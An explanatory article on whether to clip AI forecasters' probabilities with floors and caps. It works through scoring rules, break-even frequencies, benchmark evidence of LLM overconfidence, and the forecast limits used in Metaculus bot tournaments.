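# Minimum Uncertainty Rules for AI Probability Forecasts

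## What a probability floor does and how its cost is measured

A probability floor is a rule that no stated probability may fall below some small value, written e here, or rise above 1 − e. With e at 1%, every forecast must lie between 1% and 99%. The upper limit alone is called a cap. The question of whether to use a floor comes up wherever one system passes probabilities to another. It has become more pressing with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which will give a probability for almost any question about the future.

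Suppose a retailer asks an AI system how likely a particular parcel is to go missing, and the system outputs 0.1%. The retailer's software has a 1% floor, so it records 1%. The recorded risk is ten times the system's estimate, although nobody has learned anything new about the parcel.

The name for this operation is clipping, or clamping. For a forecast p the software records

max(e, min(1 − e, p))

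and anything already between the two limits passes through unchanged. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, describe a working case from Mantic, a London company that builds AI forecasters. They average the forecasts of several LLMs and then clip the result at 5% on each side. Their reason is technical: without clipping, one of the scores described below could become infinite. They add that dropping the clipping, or strengthening it, shifted the average score by a small constant and did not change their findings.

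Shrinkage is a different correction. It moves every probability part of the way toward a less certain value, usually on the log-odds scale, where p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale 50% is 0, 1% is about −4.6 and 0.1% is about −6.9. The common recipe, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by a slope and adds a constant. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) sets the two numbers by finding the pair that would have scored best over an archive of past forecasts. With a slope of 0.75 and no constant, 0.1% becomes 0.56% and 10% becomes 16%. A 1% floor would leave the 10% alone, but it would turn 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.9% into the same 1%. Clipping therefore loses the order among the smallest forecasts. Shrinkage keeps the order but also alters forecasts in the middle that may have been fine. (A slope above 1 pushes forecasts outward instead, which is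 extremizing.)

### Calibration and scores

It takes a batch of forecasts, not just one parcel, to tell whether 0.1% or 1% was the better number. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in a thousand of the parcels given a 0.1% chance of going missing does go missing.

Calibration can look good overall while the smallest probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose a system makes 10,000 forecasts, 500 of them at 0.1%, and 15 of those 500 events happen. The observed rate in that group is 3%, thirty times the stated probability. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency over all forecasts, so this group adds only 0.00145 to it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on live prediction-market questions and found calibration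 errors of 0.041 to 0.043 for three of the strongest. A thirtyfold error in a small group would not be noticeable in a total of that size.

Tail calibration, which is calibration of only the most extreme statements, is therefore treated as a separate idea. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) studies it in forecasts of UK wind speeds. Its definition has two conditions. Winds above a chosen threshold must occur as often as the forecasts imply on average, and when such a wind occurs, the forecasts must have been right about how strong it was likely to be. Only the condition on frequency carries over to a yes-or-no question. Neither tail calibration nor ordinary calibration implies the other. All three classes of model tested were poorly calibrated in the tail, including the most flexible. Adding a penalty for tail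 errors during training improved tail calibration but made ordinary calibration worse. A floor avoids that trade-off because it leaves the middle of the range unchanged, but it is much blunter because it moves every forecast in the tail to the same value.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much, as the cardinals example below shows. So evaluators also use scores, which grade each forecast against its outcome. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its best value is 0 and it has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives 0.1% to an event that happens scores −6.9, and one who gives it 0% scores minus infinity.

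Yang and colleagues use a small example to show what scoring probabilities adds to counting right and wrong predictions. An event has a true probability of 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both expect the event, so they do equally well if their predictions are only counted as right or wrong. But Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40, where lower is better. Under the log score, Bob's expected loss is infinite because he gave zero probability to an outcome that has a 40% chance of happening. Capping his forecast at 99% would reduce his worst-case loss to 4.6 log units.

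The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it, a score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the probability that she really believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. It follows that a forecaster who believes 0.1% and has to state 1% expects to lose by it. A floor on forecasts can raise the average score only when the low forecasts were too low to start with. (A floor written into the log score itself is another matter, and *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that it makes the score improper.)

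### Cromwell's rule

The best-known argument against extreme probabilities comes from Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*. Bayesian statisticians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by Bayes' rule, which makes the new belief in a hypothesis proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the old belief is exactly zero, the new belief is also zero, whatever the evidence. Lindley found this "unreasonably rigid" and proposed the extra requirement that no possibility get a probability of exactly zero. He named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

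Lindley's example is a scientist who is certain that a sequence of zeros and ones behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, this scientist still gives the next digit a 50% chance of being a one. That forecast is not extreme, but it results from assigning zero probability to every hypothesis in which the coin is not fair. Lindley made one exception to the rule, for matters of logic such as the millionth digit of π, which a long and accurate calculation can settle.

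Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point in log-odds. Certainty corresponds to infinite log-odds, so no finite amount of evidence can move a belief to certainty.

These arguments rule out probabilities of 0 and 1, but they give no reason to prefer 1% to 0.1%, or to one in a million, which Lindley elsewhere thought enough for the possibility that the moon is made of green cheese. A small probability rises quickly when the evidence is strong. If the courier reports a fire in the van, and such a report is a thousand times likelier when the parcel is lost than when it is safe, a 0.1% probability of loss rises to about 50%. Two independent pieces of evidence of that strength do the same for a probability of one in a million. Raising 0.1% to 1% by rule multiplies the odds by about ten without any evidence, as much as a report ten times likelier when the parcel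 is lost would.

Keeping the log score finite doesn't determine what the limit should be either. Mantic's limit of 5% keeps the score finite, but so would a limit of one in a million. The Brier score is bounded, so it needs no limit. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, report both scores for the confidence that AI agents state at each step of a task.

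A floor as high as 1% has to rest on something else, and the obvious candidate is the chance that the reasoning behind the small number is wrong. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* discusses a creationist's calculation that put the odds against a living cell arising by chance at 10 to the power 4,478,296 to one. Nobody has that kind of confidence in the assumptions of a calculation. To put it in symbols, let r be the stated probability, w the share of cases in which the reasoning fails, and g how often the event happens in those cases. The event then happens with frequency

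(1 − w)r + wg

If r is 0.1%, w is 2% and g is 50%, the probability comes to about 1.1%, so a 1% floor would be close to the truth. If w is 0.1% instead, the probability is 0.15%, and the floor would be far too high. The argument from fallible reasoning is sound, but it doesn't give values for w and g, which have to be measured.

### The break-even frequency

A floor helps only if the low forecasts are wrong by enough. We can calculate how wrong they must be, first under the log score, by considering all the events that the forecaster puts at r and the floor raises to e.

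If the event does not happen, the score would have been ln(1 − r) and is now ln(1 − e). The floor has cost

A = ln((1 − r)/(1 − e))

If the event does happen, the score would have been ln r and is now ln e. The floor has gained

B = ln(e/r)

When the events happen with frequency f, the average gain per forecast is fB − (1 − f)A. This is zero at

f = A/(A + B)

which is the break-even frequency. Above it the floor improves the average score and below it the floor does harm.

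For the parcel, r is 0.1% and e is 1%, so A is about 0.009 and B is about 2.3. The gain in score from one lost parcel offsets the losses from roughly 254 parcels that arrive safely, and the break-even frequency is about 0.39%.

The same steps work for the Brier score. The floor worsens the score by e² − r² when the event does not happen and improves it by (1 − r)² − (1 − e)² when it does. Setting the average change to zero and cancelling the common factor e − r gives f = (r + e)/2, which is 0.55% for the parcel.

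| Stated probability r | Floor e | Break-even, log score | Break-even, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.72% | 0.75% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.39% | 0.55% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.22% | 0.505% |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 0.11% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 5% | 2.50% | 3.00% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1.27% | 2.55% |

In every row, the break-even frequency is well below the floor. A 1% floor can improve the log score on parcels that go missing 0.4% of the time, even though 1% is two and a half times the true rate. The more extreme the stated probability, the less often the forecaster has to be wrong for the floor to improve the score.

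If the true rate is 0.1%, as stated, the floor worsens the log score by about 0.0067 log units per forecast. If the true rate is 3%, the floor improves the score by about 0.060, nine times as much. A retailer who does not know which rate is right, but gives 3% at least a 10% chance, should expect the floor to improve the log score. This is the strongest numerical argument for floors, and it depends entirely on 3% being a realistic possibility.

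A 1% floor barely changes the Brier score. It worsens the expected score by 0.00008 per forecast when the true rate is 0.1% and improves it by 0.00044 when the true rate is 3%. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the best model scored 0.184 and the market prices scored 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. Such a floor would hardly affect a ranking by Brier score whether it helped or hurt, so the ranking cannot be used to show that the floor is harmless.

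The break-even frequency can also be used to calculate how often the system's reasoning must fail to justify the floor. In the parcel example, if half of parcels are lost when the reasoning fails, a failure rate of about 0.6% is enough under the log score. If only one in ten is lost in those cases, the failure rate must be about 3%.

The f in these formulas is the recorded frequency, and some outcomes are recorded incorrectly, a problem forecasters call resolution error or label noise. If clerks enter 0.5% of outcomes the wrong way round, parcels that go missing 0.1% of the time will appear to go missing about 0.6% of the time. The floor then improves both scores even though a forecast of 0.1% was exactly right. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, cite error rates of 1 to 5% for questions that software resolves by searching the web.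 For a simple model in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share η of outcomes is flipped, they show that the best clipping limit under the log score is 2η/(1 + 2η), or nearly 2% when η is 1%. A retailer with records like that would have reason to clip forecasts before scoring them, but not before deciding what to do about a parcel.

### The effect on a decision

Insuring the parcel costs $5, and the goods are worth $1,000. Insurance is worth buying when the probability of loss is above 0.5%, because the expected loss is then more than $5. In general, the threshold is the cost divided by the loss.

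The retailer should not insure at 0.1% but should at the recorded 1%. Since the software can never record less than 1%, the retailer will now insure every parcel, and the AI system's output no longer affects the decision. Insuring a thousand parcels costs $5,000. That covers about $1,000 in losses if the true rate is 0.1%, and about $30,000 if it is 3%.

The floor harms decisions only when the threshold lies between the stated probability and the floor. If insurance cost $50, the threshold would be 5%, and neither 0.1% nor 1% would reach it, so the floor would not change the decision. If all of a receiving system's thresholds lie above the floor, the floor does not make its decisions worse.

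Gneiting and Raftery present a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that connects these thresholds to the scores. A proper score for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighted total over decision problems of this kind, one for each ratio q of cost to loss. The Brier score weights every ratio equally, while the log score weights them by 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows very large near 0 and 1.

This explains the two break-even formulas. For a single decision with threshold q between r and e, the floor helps when the event happens more often than q. For a score, the break-even frequency is the average of q over the range from r to e, using that score's weights. Equal weights give the midpoint, (r + e)/2. The log score gives more weight to the low end, so its break-even frequency is 0.39% rather than 0.55%. A user that knows its own costs needs neither average. The retailer, for example, only has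 to find out whether parcels marked 0.1% go missing more than 0.5% of the time.

### Many exclusive outcomes

In some sets of forecasts, only one can come true. If 200 people are candidates for a post and each gets at least 1%, the probabilities add up to at least 200%. Somebody then has to rescale them to 100%, which lowers the favourites' probabilities.

Suppose the AI system gives three favourites 40%, 30% and 20%, and divides the remaining 10% among the other 197 candidates, about 0.05% each. The floor raises each of the 197 to 1%, which brings the total to 287%. Dividing every probability by 2.87 restores the total to 100%, but it leaves the leading candidate with 13.9% instead of 40% and the outsiders with a combined 69% instead of 10%. Each outsider now has 0.35%, which is below the 1% floor. If one of the three favourites wins, the forecast scores about 1.05 log units worse than it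 would have without the floor.

With exactly 100 outcomes, the only forecast that satisfies a 1% floor and totals 100% gives each outcome 1%. Paleka and colleagues use this forecast to show why calibration is not enough. When one of 100 cardinals will become pope, a forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated but has said nothing useful. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster looks worse on calibration, since one in five of the front-runners wins and none of the others do, but is plainly better informed. Scored as 100 separate yes-or-no questions, the flat forecast has a total log loss of 5.6 and the informed one 3.2. Raising the 95 outsiders to 1% without rescaling increases the informed forecaster's loss to about 3.7, which removes about a fifth of the advantage over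 the flat forecast.

AI forecasting systems routinely encounter such sets. The data of Yang and colleagues contain 1,367 events divided into 72,136 yes-or-no markets, about 53 per event. The markets in some events are mutually exclusive, as with the winner of the NBA championship, but an event such as whom President Trump will officially meet in 2025 can have any number of yes answers, so a floor creates no contradiction there. Software that clips each market separately cannot detect this difference.

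### How much data a small probability needs

The arguments so far all depend on how often events happen among the forecasts that a floor changes. Estimating a small frequency takes a lot of data. If an event has probability p on each of n independent occasions, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if the event has not happened in n trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence.

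Medical researchers know this as the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but warns that seeing no side effects does not show that a drug has none. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used the rule to plan a study of a painkiller. Finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would have allowed 95% confidence that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

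The retailer would need about 3,000 parcels to arrive without a loss before its record supported a loss rate as low as 0.1%. It would need fewer to judge only whether the floor hurts. Around 770 safe parcels would put the rate below the log-score break-even of 0.39%, and 600 would put it below the insurance threshold of 0.5%. A hundred safe parcels would be weak evidence of a low rate, since even at a true rate of 1% there is a 37% chance that all of them arrive.

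These counts assume independent cases. Fifty-three markets on one championship do not amount to 53 trials, because a single result settles them all.

A floor can also depend on the amount of data. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026), a study of sports forecasts, bases some estimates on as few as 20 games. Raw frequencies would give a probability of zero to any combination of results that never occurred in those games, so the study uses Laplace smoothing, which estimates the probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k occurrences in n games. No occurrence in 20 games gives 4.5%, and none in 998 gives 0.1%, so a fixed 1% floor would be too low for the small samples and too high for a large one. Smoothing greatly improved the log score of the simple frequency forecasts used as a benchmark.

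The rule of three is less suitable for this purpose because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance has companies use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects found only after a drug went on sale, and this can make a side effect that no trial observed look more common than it is.

An LLM's 0.1% forecast on a one-off question is usually not based on a count of repeated trials. The nearest substitute is the model's combined record on thousands of other questions where its forecasts were equally extreme.

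## How often language models are wrong when they are nearly certain

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and in *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to using a fixed set of human forecasts to judge AI systems that keep improving.

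The Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, avoids this problem because people and AI systems enter it together. In August 2026, an AI system led the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top humans on both tests. In a separate Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, but this lead was far from statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

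These results are all averages, and a few extreme forecasts can decide an average. Under the scoring rule in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bot team scores 100 × ln(b/h) when an event happens, where b is the bots' probability and h is the professionals'. If the bots gave 1% and the professionals gave 10% to an event that happened, the bots would lose 230 points. That is 2.3 points per question over the 99 questions of the spring 2026 contest, more than the 1.25 points per question by which the bots lost. If the event did not happen, the bots would gain only about 10 points. A near-tie over 99 questions is therefore weak evidence of whether the bots' 1% forecasts are any good.

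The bot team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was also the median of its members' forecasts, so one bot's large error had little effect. Someone who relies on a single bot doesn't have this protection. Bot makers quoted in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describe one such error, in which a bot mistakes an open question for a settled one and gives a nearly certain forecast.

### KalshiBench

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, directly measured errors at high confidence. The test, KalshiBench, gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. More than half concern sports, politics or entertainment. All 300 closed in October or November 2025, after the models' stated training cutoffs, and 40% resolved yes. The prompt contained the question and its resolution criteria, but no news. Each model had to answer yes or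 no, then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was yes.

The models answered 64% to 69% of the questions correctly. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time.

| Model | Wrong when over 90% confident | Times it answered yes | Times it gave yes 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.8% | 109 | 123 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.7% | 96 | 257 |
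| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 27.7% | 69 | 299 |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 81 | 222 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.4% | 72 | 180 |

Nel reports error rates above 70%, 80% and 90% confidence, but none above 95%.

The last two columns, which are totals from Nel's results, show that GPT-5.2 gave yes a probability of at least 50% on 299 questions but answered yes on only 69. A model that follows the instructions should do both about equally often. GPT-5.2 seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so a confident no was recorded as a confident yes. Nel treated the numbers as probabilities of yes, which gave GPT-5.2 the worst calibration error of the five models, 0.395, and led to the conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration. If the numbers instead express confidence in the chosen answer, GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time, a gap of 15 percentage points rather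 than 40. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen seem to have mixed the two meanings.

The error rates in the table are more reliable, because they compare each yes-or-no answer with what happened. The models were overconfident, but only Claude's probabilities are consistent enough with its answers to test a floor on them.

Claude gave 36 events a probability below 10%, averaging 5.4%, and seven of them (19.4%) happened. It gave 20 events a probability of 90% or more, averaging 94.6%, and six of them did not happen.

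### Which floor would have helped

A 1% floor would have been nearly useless for the low group. The average forecast was 14 percentage points too low, and the floor could have raised it by less than half a point.

A 10% floor would have raised the whole group to 10%. If every forecast in the group is treated as 5.4%, the floor improves the log score when events happen more than 7.5% of the time, and the Brier score when they happen more than 7.7% of the time. Events happened at more than twice those rates, so the floor would have improved both scores. The same thresholds apply to the failure rate for forecasts of 94.6%, which was 30%. For the low group alone, any floor up to about 33% would have improved the Brier score, although a floor above 10% would also change other forecasts.

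Limits of 10% and 90% together would have improved Claude's Brier score over all 300 questions only from 0.227 to about 0.224. Many of the errors lay elsewhere. Of the 24 events that Claude put between 70% and 80%, for example, just 13 happened, and no reasonable cap would have touched those forecasts. Nel recommends recalibrating the whole range, by Platt scaling or a similar method. (In other tests models hedge too much toward 50%, which calls for extremizing instead.)

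Seven events out of 36 is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency is wide, from about 8% to 36%. Even the bottom of that range is slightly above the break-even frequency for a 10% floor, so the evidence for such a floor is fairly good when this model answers questions like these without access to news.

It is much weaker evidence about the systems people use now. Newer models have overtaken all five, and the leading forecasting systems search for current information and combine several forecasts. The July 2026 ForecastBench announcement ranks such systems by average accuracy and gives no error rate for their most confident forecasts. Matching the accuracy of superforecasters makes errors as frequent as Claude's less likely, but it does not show how often events given a 1% chance occur.

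### Forecasts of growth

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) tested the tails of forecasts of quantities such as case counts and prices. It found a class of questions on which more capable models forecast worse. The study covered 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests.

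For each quantity the models gave five values, the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A model that puts the 90th percentile at 5,000 cases is saying there is a 10% chance of more than 5,000. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is z or less, y is the actual outcome, and the term in square brackets is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score at threshold z, and the CRPS adds up these scores over all possible thresholds.

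The first experiment used ForecastBench-Sim, a benchmark built on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building empires. Computer players compete until the researchers pause the game at some turn and convert its state into a written report. The models then forecast what comes next, such as the size of the Romans' treasury. Because each game is newly generated, no model can have seen the outcome in training.

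Merrill and colleagues then compared the models' capability ranking with their forecasting ranking. A correlation of +1 would mean that a more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse. The correlation was +0.67 at the shortest of seven horizons and −0.42 at the longest (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02).

The researchers scored each percentile separately with the pinball loss to locate the error. For a 90th percentile q and an outcome y, this loss is 0.1 × (q − y) if the outcome is below q, and 0.9 × (y − q) if it is above. On the four quantities that often fall during a game (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), the correlation for the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. The 10th percentile changed little. The more capable models still allowed for a decline, but they set the upper end of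 the range too high because they detected the growth sooner and projected it further, past the point where it stopped.

To isolate the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grow exponentially until a public-health intervention brings them down. They showed the models 60 steps of the growth phase as unlabelled numbers. The correlation was −0.62, compared with +0.61 in a control experiment with linear growth and the same kind of crash. A crash therefore reverses the ranking only when the growth before it is accelerating.

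Companies' models differ in size, training data and much else, so a correlation across them cannot show why the capable ones have the problem. The researchers therefore also compared four versions of Llama 3.1. At both 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, they tested the base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. On the simulated epidemics at 210 steps, the larger size and the further training each made forecasts worse, and the two effects compounded. The further training raised the error at least tenfold on 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, but never did so on straight-line series without a crash. Llama 3.1 is an old model, and "further training" combines several steps, but this comparison is the study's best evidence that the pattern is more than a difference between companies.

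### Real epidemics, house prices and inflation

The ranking also reversed on real data. The correlation was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, −0.67 for house prices in 19 American cities after 2005, and −0.59 for 12 episodes of hyperinflation. The researchers chose these examples knowing that the growth had ended, so the examples can't be used to judge how often the problem arises.

Measles gives a fairer test because the researchers did not select seasons for severity. The data cover 1,339 seasons in individual American states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. More capable models had higher 90th percentiles, which helped in seasons with large outbreaks but did more harm in ordinary seasons, which were far more common. The correlation did not reverse for influenza, where growth is less explosive.

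Telling the models the country and start date reversed the result for COVID-19, to +0.39. It had essentially no effect for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)", but it still followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times the eventual value.

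Because the CRPS is in the units of the series, one forecast in the millions can outweigh hundreds of sensible ones in the average. Five models had average errors of more than 100,000 measles cases at twenty weeks. The results show that capable models' worst overshoots are larger, but not that their typical forecasts are worse. The larger overshoots still matter to anyone planning hospital beds from a single forecast.

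### Why yes-or-no scores reverse the ranking

Merrill and colleagues also turned the five percentiles into answers to yes-or-no questions and scored those answers with the Brier score. For the four Freeciv quantities that often fall, the same forecasts gave a correlation at the longest horizon of −0.50 under the CRPS and +0.50 under the Brier score.

A small example shows how both can be right. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease today and 800 will have it in two months.

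| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of more than 1,000 cases | 70% | 65% |
| 90th percentile | 5,000 | 300,000 |
| Brier score at 1,000 cases | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Pinball loss of the 90th percentile | 420 | 29,920 |

Model B scores better on whether cases will exceed today's 1,000. That score depends only on how much probability B puts above 1,000, so it is the same whether B's upper range ends at 5,000 or 300,000. The CRPS also counts higher thresholds, where B gives substantial probabilities to events that do not happen.

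The reversal did not appear for measles, where the Brier score had almost no relation to capability. But a benchmark with questions about only one obvious threshold would have missed the problem there too. Merrill and colleagues recommend using the CRPS or the log score, or adding yes-or-no questions about high thresholds. ForecastBench had only yes-or-no questions as of October 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about percentiles in the fall of 2026.

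### What a floor does to a misplaced distribution

A floor cannot correct Model B's forecast, which gives a 65% chance of more than 1,000 cases and a 10% chance of more than 300,000. A 1% floor changes neither number. Even a 10% floor has no effect for thresholds between a model's 10th and 90th percentiles, because the implied probabilities are already between 10% and 90%.

At higher case counts, a floor makes the forecast worse. If Model B gives a 0.5% chance of more than ten million cases, that is probably already too high, and a 1% floor doubles it. Floors are meant for probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, but Model B has put too much probability on very large numbers. The fix is to lower its percentiles, for instance by checking how high case counts rose in earlier epidemics before they fell. A downstream system that receives only probabilities for yes-or-no questions may be unable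 to detect the problem.

### Human forecasts near 0 and 1

The largest set of human forecasts for comparison comes from *The knowability of the future*, a preprint by Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Sachar and Gilead that *PNAS* published in October 2026. It covers about a million resolved questions from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and the forecasting platform Metaculus. On all four platforms and in many subject areas, events given a p% chance happened about p% of the time. The published summary, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), also mentions "systematic tendencies toward over- or underestimation in highly consequential areas".

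The summary gives no separate figure for forecasts near 0 and 1. Events given a 1% chance could happen 3% of the time without noticeably changing the overall result.

The study and KalshiBench both use questions from Kalshi, but they are not directly comparable because traders can follow the news until a market closes, while the models in KalshiBench had no news at all. Human crowds also have trouble with some subjects. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that markets did worse on epidemics than simple statistical forecasts.

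### How few events fall in the lowest bins

The human study's one great advantage is its size. If a tenth of its million questions had forecasts near 1%, about 1,000 of those events would happen, and chance alone would move the measured rate only between about 0.94% and 1.06%. But the estimates become less precise when researchers divide the questions among the study's four platforms and twelve subject areas. If those 100,000 forecasts were spread evenly over all 48 combinations, each would have about 21 events, and a true rate of 1% could easily show up as 0.6% or 1.4%.

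Tests of language models are far smaller. DeepSeek gave only ten events in KalshiBench a probability below 10%, and two of them happened. Even if none had happened, ten forecasts would be weak evidence that the model's low probabilities are reliable, as in the example of the hundred safe parcels.

A 1% floor improves the log score of forecasts at 0.1% only if the events happen more often than the break-even frequency of 0.39%. Seven events in 700 such forecasts would be just enough to show this with 95% confidence. KalshiBench has only 300 questions in total. ForecastBench runs a round of 500 questions every two weeks, so about a year of rounds could supply 700 such forecasts if a system made them often enough.

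Those forecasts would also have to be reasonably independent, and errors tend to cluster by subject. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. A single miss at 5% is unremarkable, but Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. If a hundred low forecasts rest on the same mistaken view of AI progress, many of them can be wrong together.

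## Caps on forecasts in Metaculus's bot tournaments

People who build forecasting bots have to decide on a cap long before they have hundreds of extreme forecasts to learn from. In Metaculus's bot tournaments, they do so with prize money at stake and under a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident errors.

A bot in these tournaments searches for news, asks one or more LLMs for a forecast and submits the result without human help. The spring 2026 tournament ran from January to April, with 297 scored questions and a prize pool of $50,000. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. According to Metaculus, 173 bots took part, 111 of them from outside the company. Of the questions, 56% were yes-or-no, 31% were numeric and the rest were multiple-choice. *Programming Prescience* (2026), an interview study of 15 bot makers, explains that Metaculus also supplies a template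 bot, which entrants can change as they like.

The ranking depends on the peer score, which compares each bot with its rivals. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula as

100 × (ln p − ln G)

Here p is the probability that the bot gave to the actual outcome, and G is the geometric mean of the other forecasters' probabilities for that outcome. If G is 60%, a bot that gave 90% gains 41 points and a bot that gave 30% loses 69. Metaculus adds up these scores over the season. Metaculus says it prefers a logarithmic score to the Brier score because one of its main goals is to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where the log score is more sensitive.

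### The range that Metaculus accepts

Metaculus accepts yes-or-no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. This is already a probability floor, with e at 0.1%, and it applies to both humans and bots. It limits the worst possible peer score on these questions to −691, which a bot gets if it gives 0.1% to the outcome that occurs and all its rivals give that outcome 99.9%.

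The template bot seems to have worked within a narrower range. Documentation for an early version of *forecasting-tools*, the software package behind the template, gives 1% and 99% as the limits for a yes-or-no forecast. One spring entrant, who changed little in the template except the prompt, reported having "allowed" forecasts of 0.1% and 99.9%, which suggests the template did not already permit them.

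On a numeric question, a bot submits a probability distribution, usually in 200 bins. Metaculus adds a uniform layer with a density of 0.01 to every distribution, so each bin gets at least 0.005%. This limits the worst score much as a floor does, but it raises all the bins, not just the lowest ones. Metaculus also announced in *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* that no bin could hold more than 20% of the probability, down from 59%.

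Metaculus's server also rejects a numeric forecast that puts almost no probability inside the question's range. Metaculus acknowledges that bots therefore avoid penalties for their worst numeric forecasts. Suppose a question about monthly aircraft deliveries has a range of 0 to 150. A bot that mistakes the unit for dollars and forecasts four million cannot submit its forecast, so it scores 0 on the question. It could lose a hundred points or more by confidently forecasting 20 deliveries when the answer is 60.

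### What an extreme forecast earns

A bot that is nearly sure of an answer may have to choose between 99% and 99.9%. Choosing 99.9% instead of 99% gains 100 × ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.9 points, if the answer is right, and loses 100 × ln(0.01/0.001), or about 230 points, if it is wrong. The rivals' forecasts don't affect this choice, because they change the score by the same amount either way. So 99.9% is the better choice only if fewer than about one such forecast in 255 is wrong, which is the break-even frequency of 0.39% from the parcel example.

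Lower caps cost more and save more. The table shows what each cap does to a forecast of 99.9%.

| Cap | Points lost if the forecast is right | Points saved if it is wrong | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9 | 230 | 1 in 255 |
| 97% | 2.9 | 340 | 1 in 116 |
| 95% | 5.0 | 391 | 1 in 79 |
| 90% | 10.4 | 461 | 1 in 45 |

A season has too few questions for the small gains from going above 99% to add up to much. About 166 of the spring questions were yes-or-no. A bot that put 99.9% on the right answer to every one of them would have finished only 150 points ahead of the same bot with a 99% cap, and a single wrong answer at 99.9% would have lost it 230 points relative to the capped bot.

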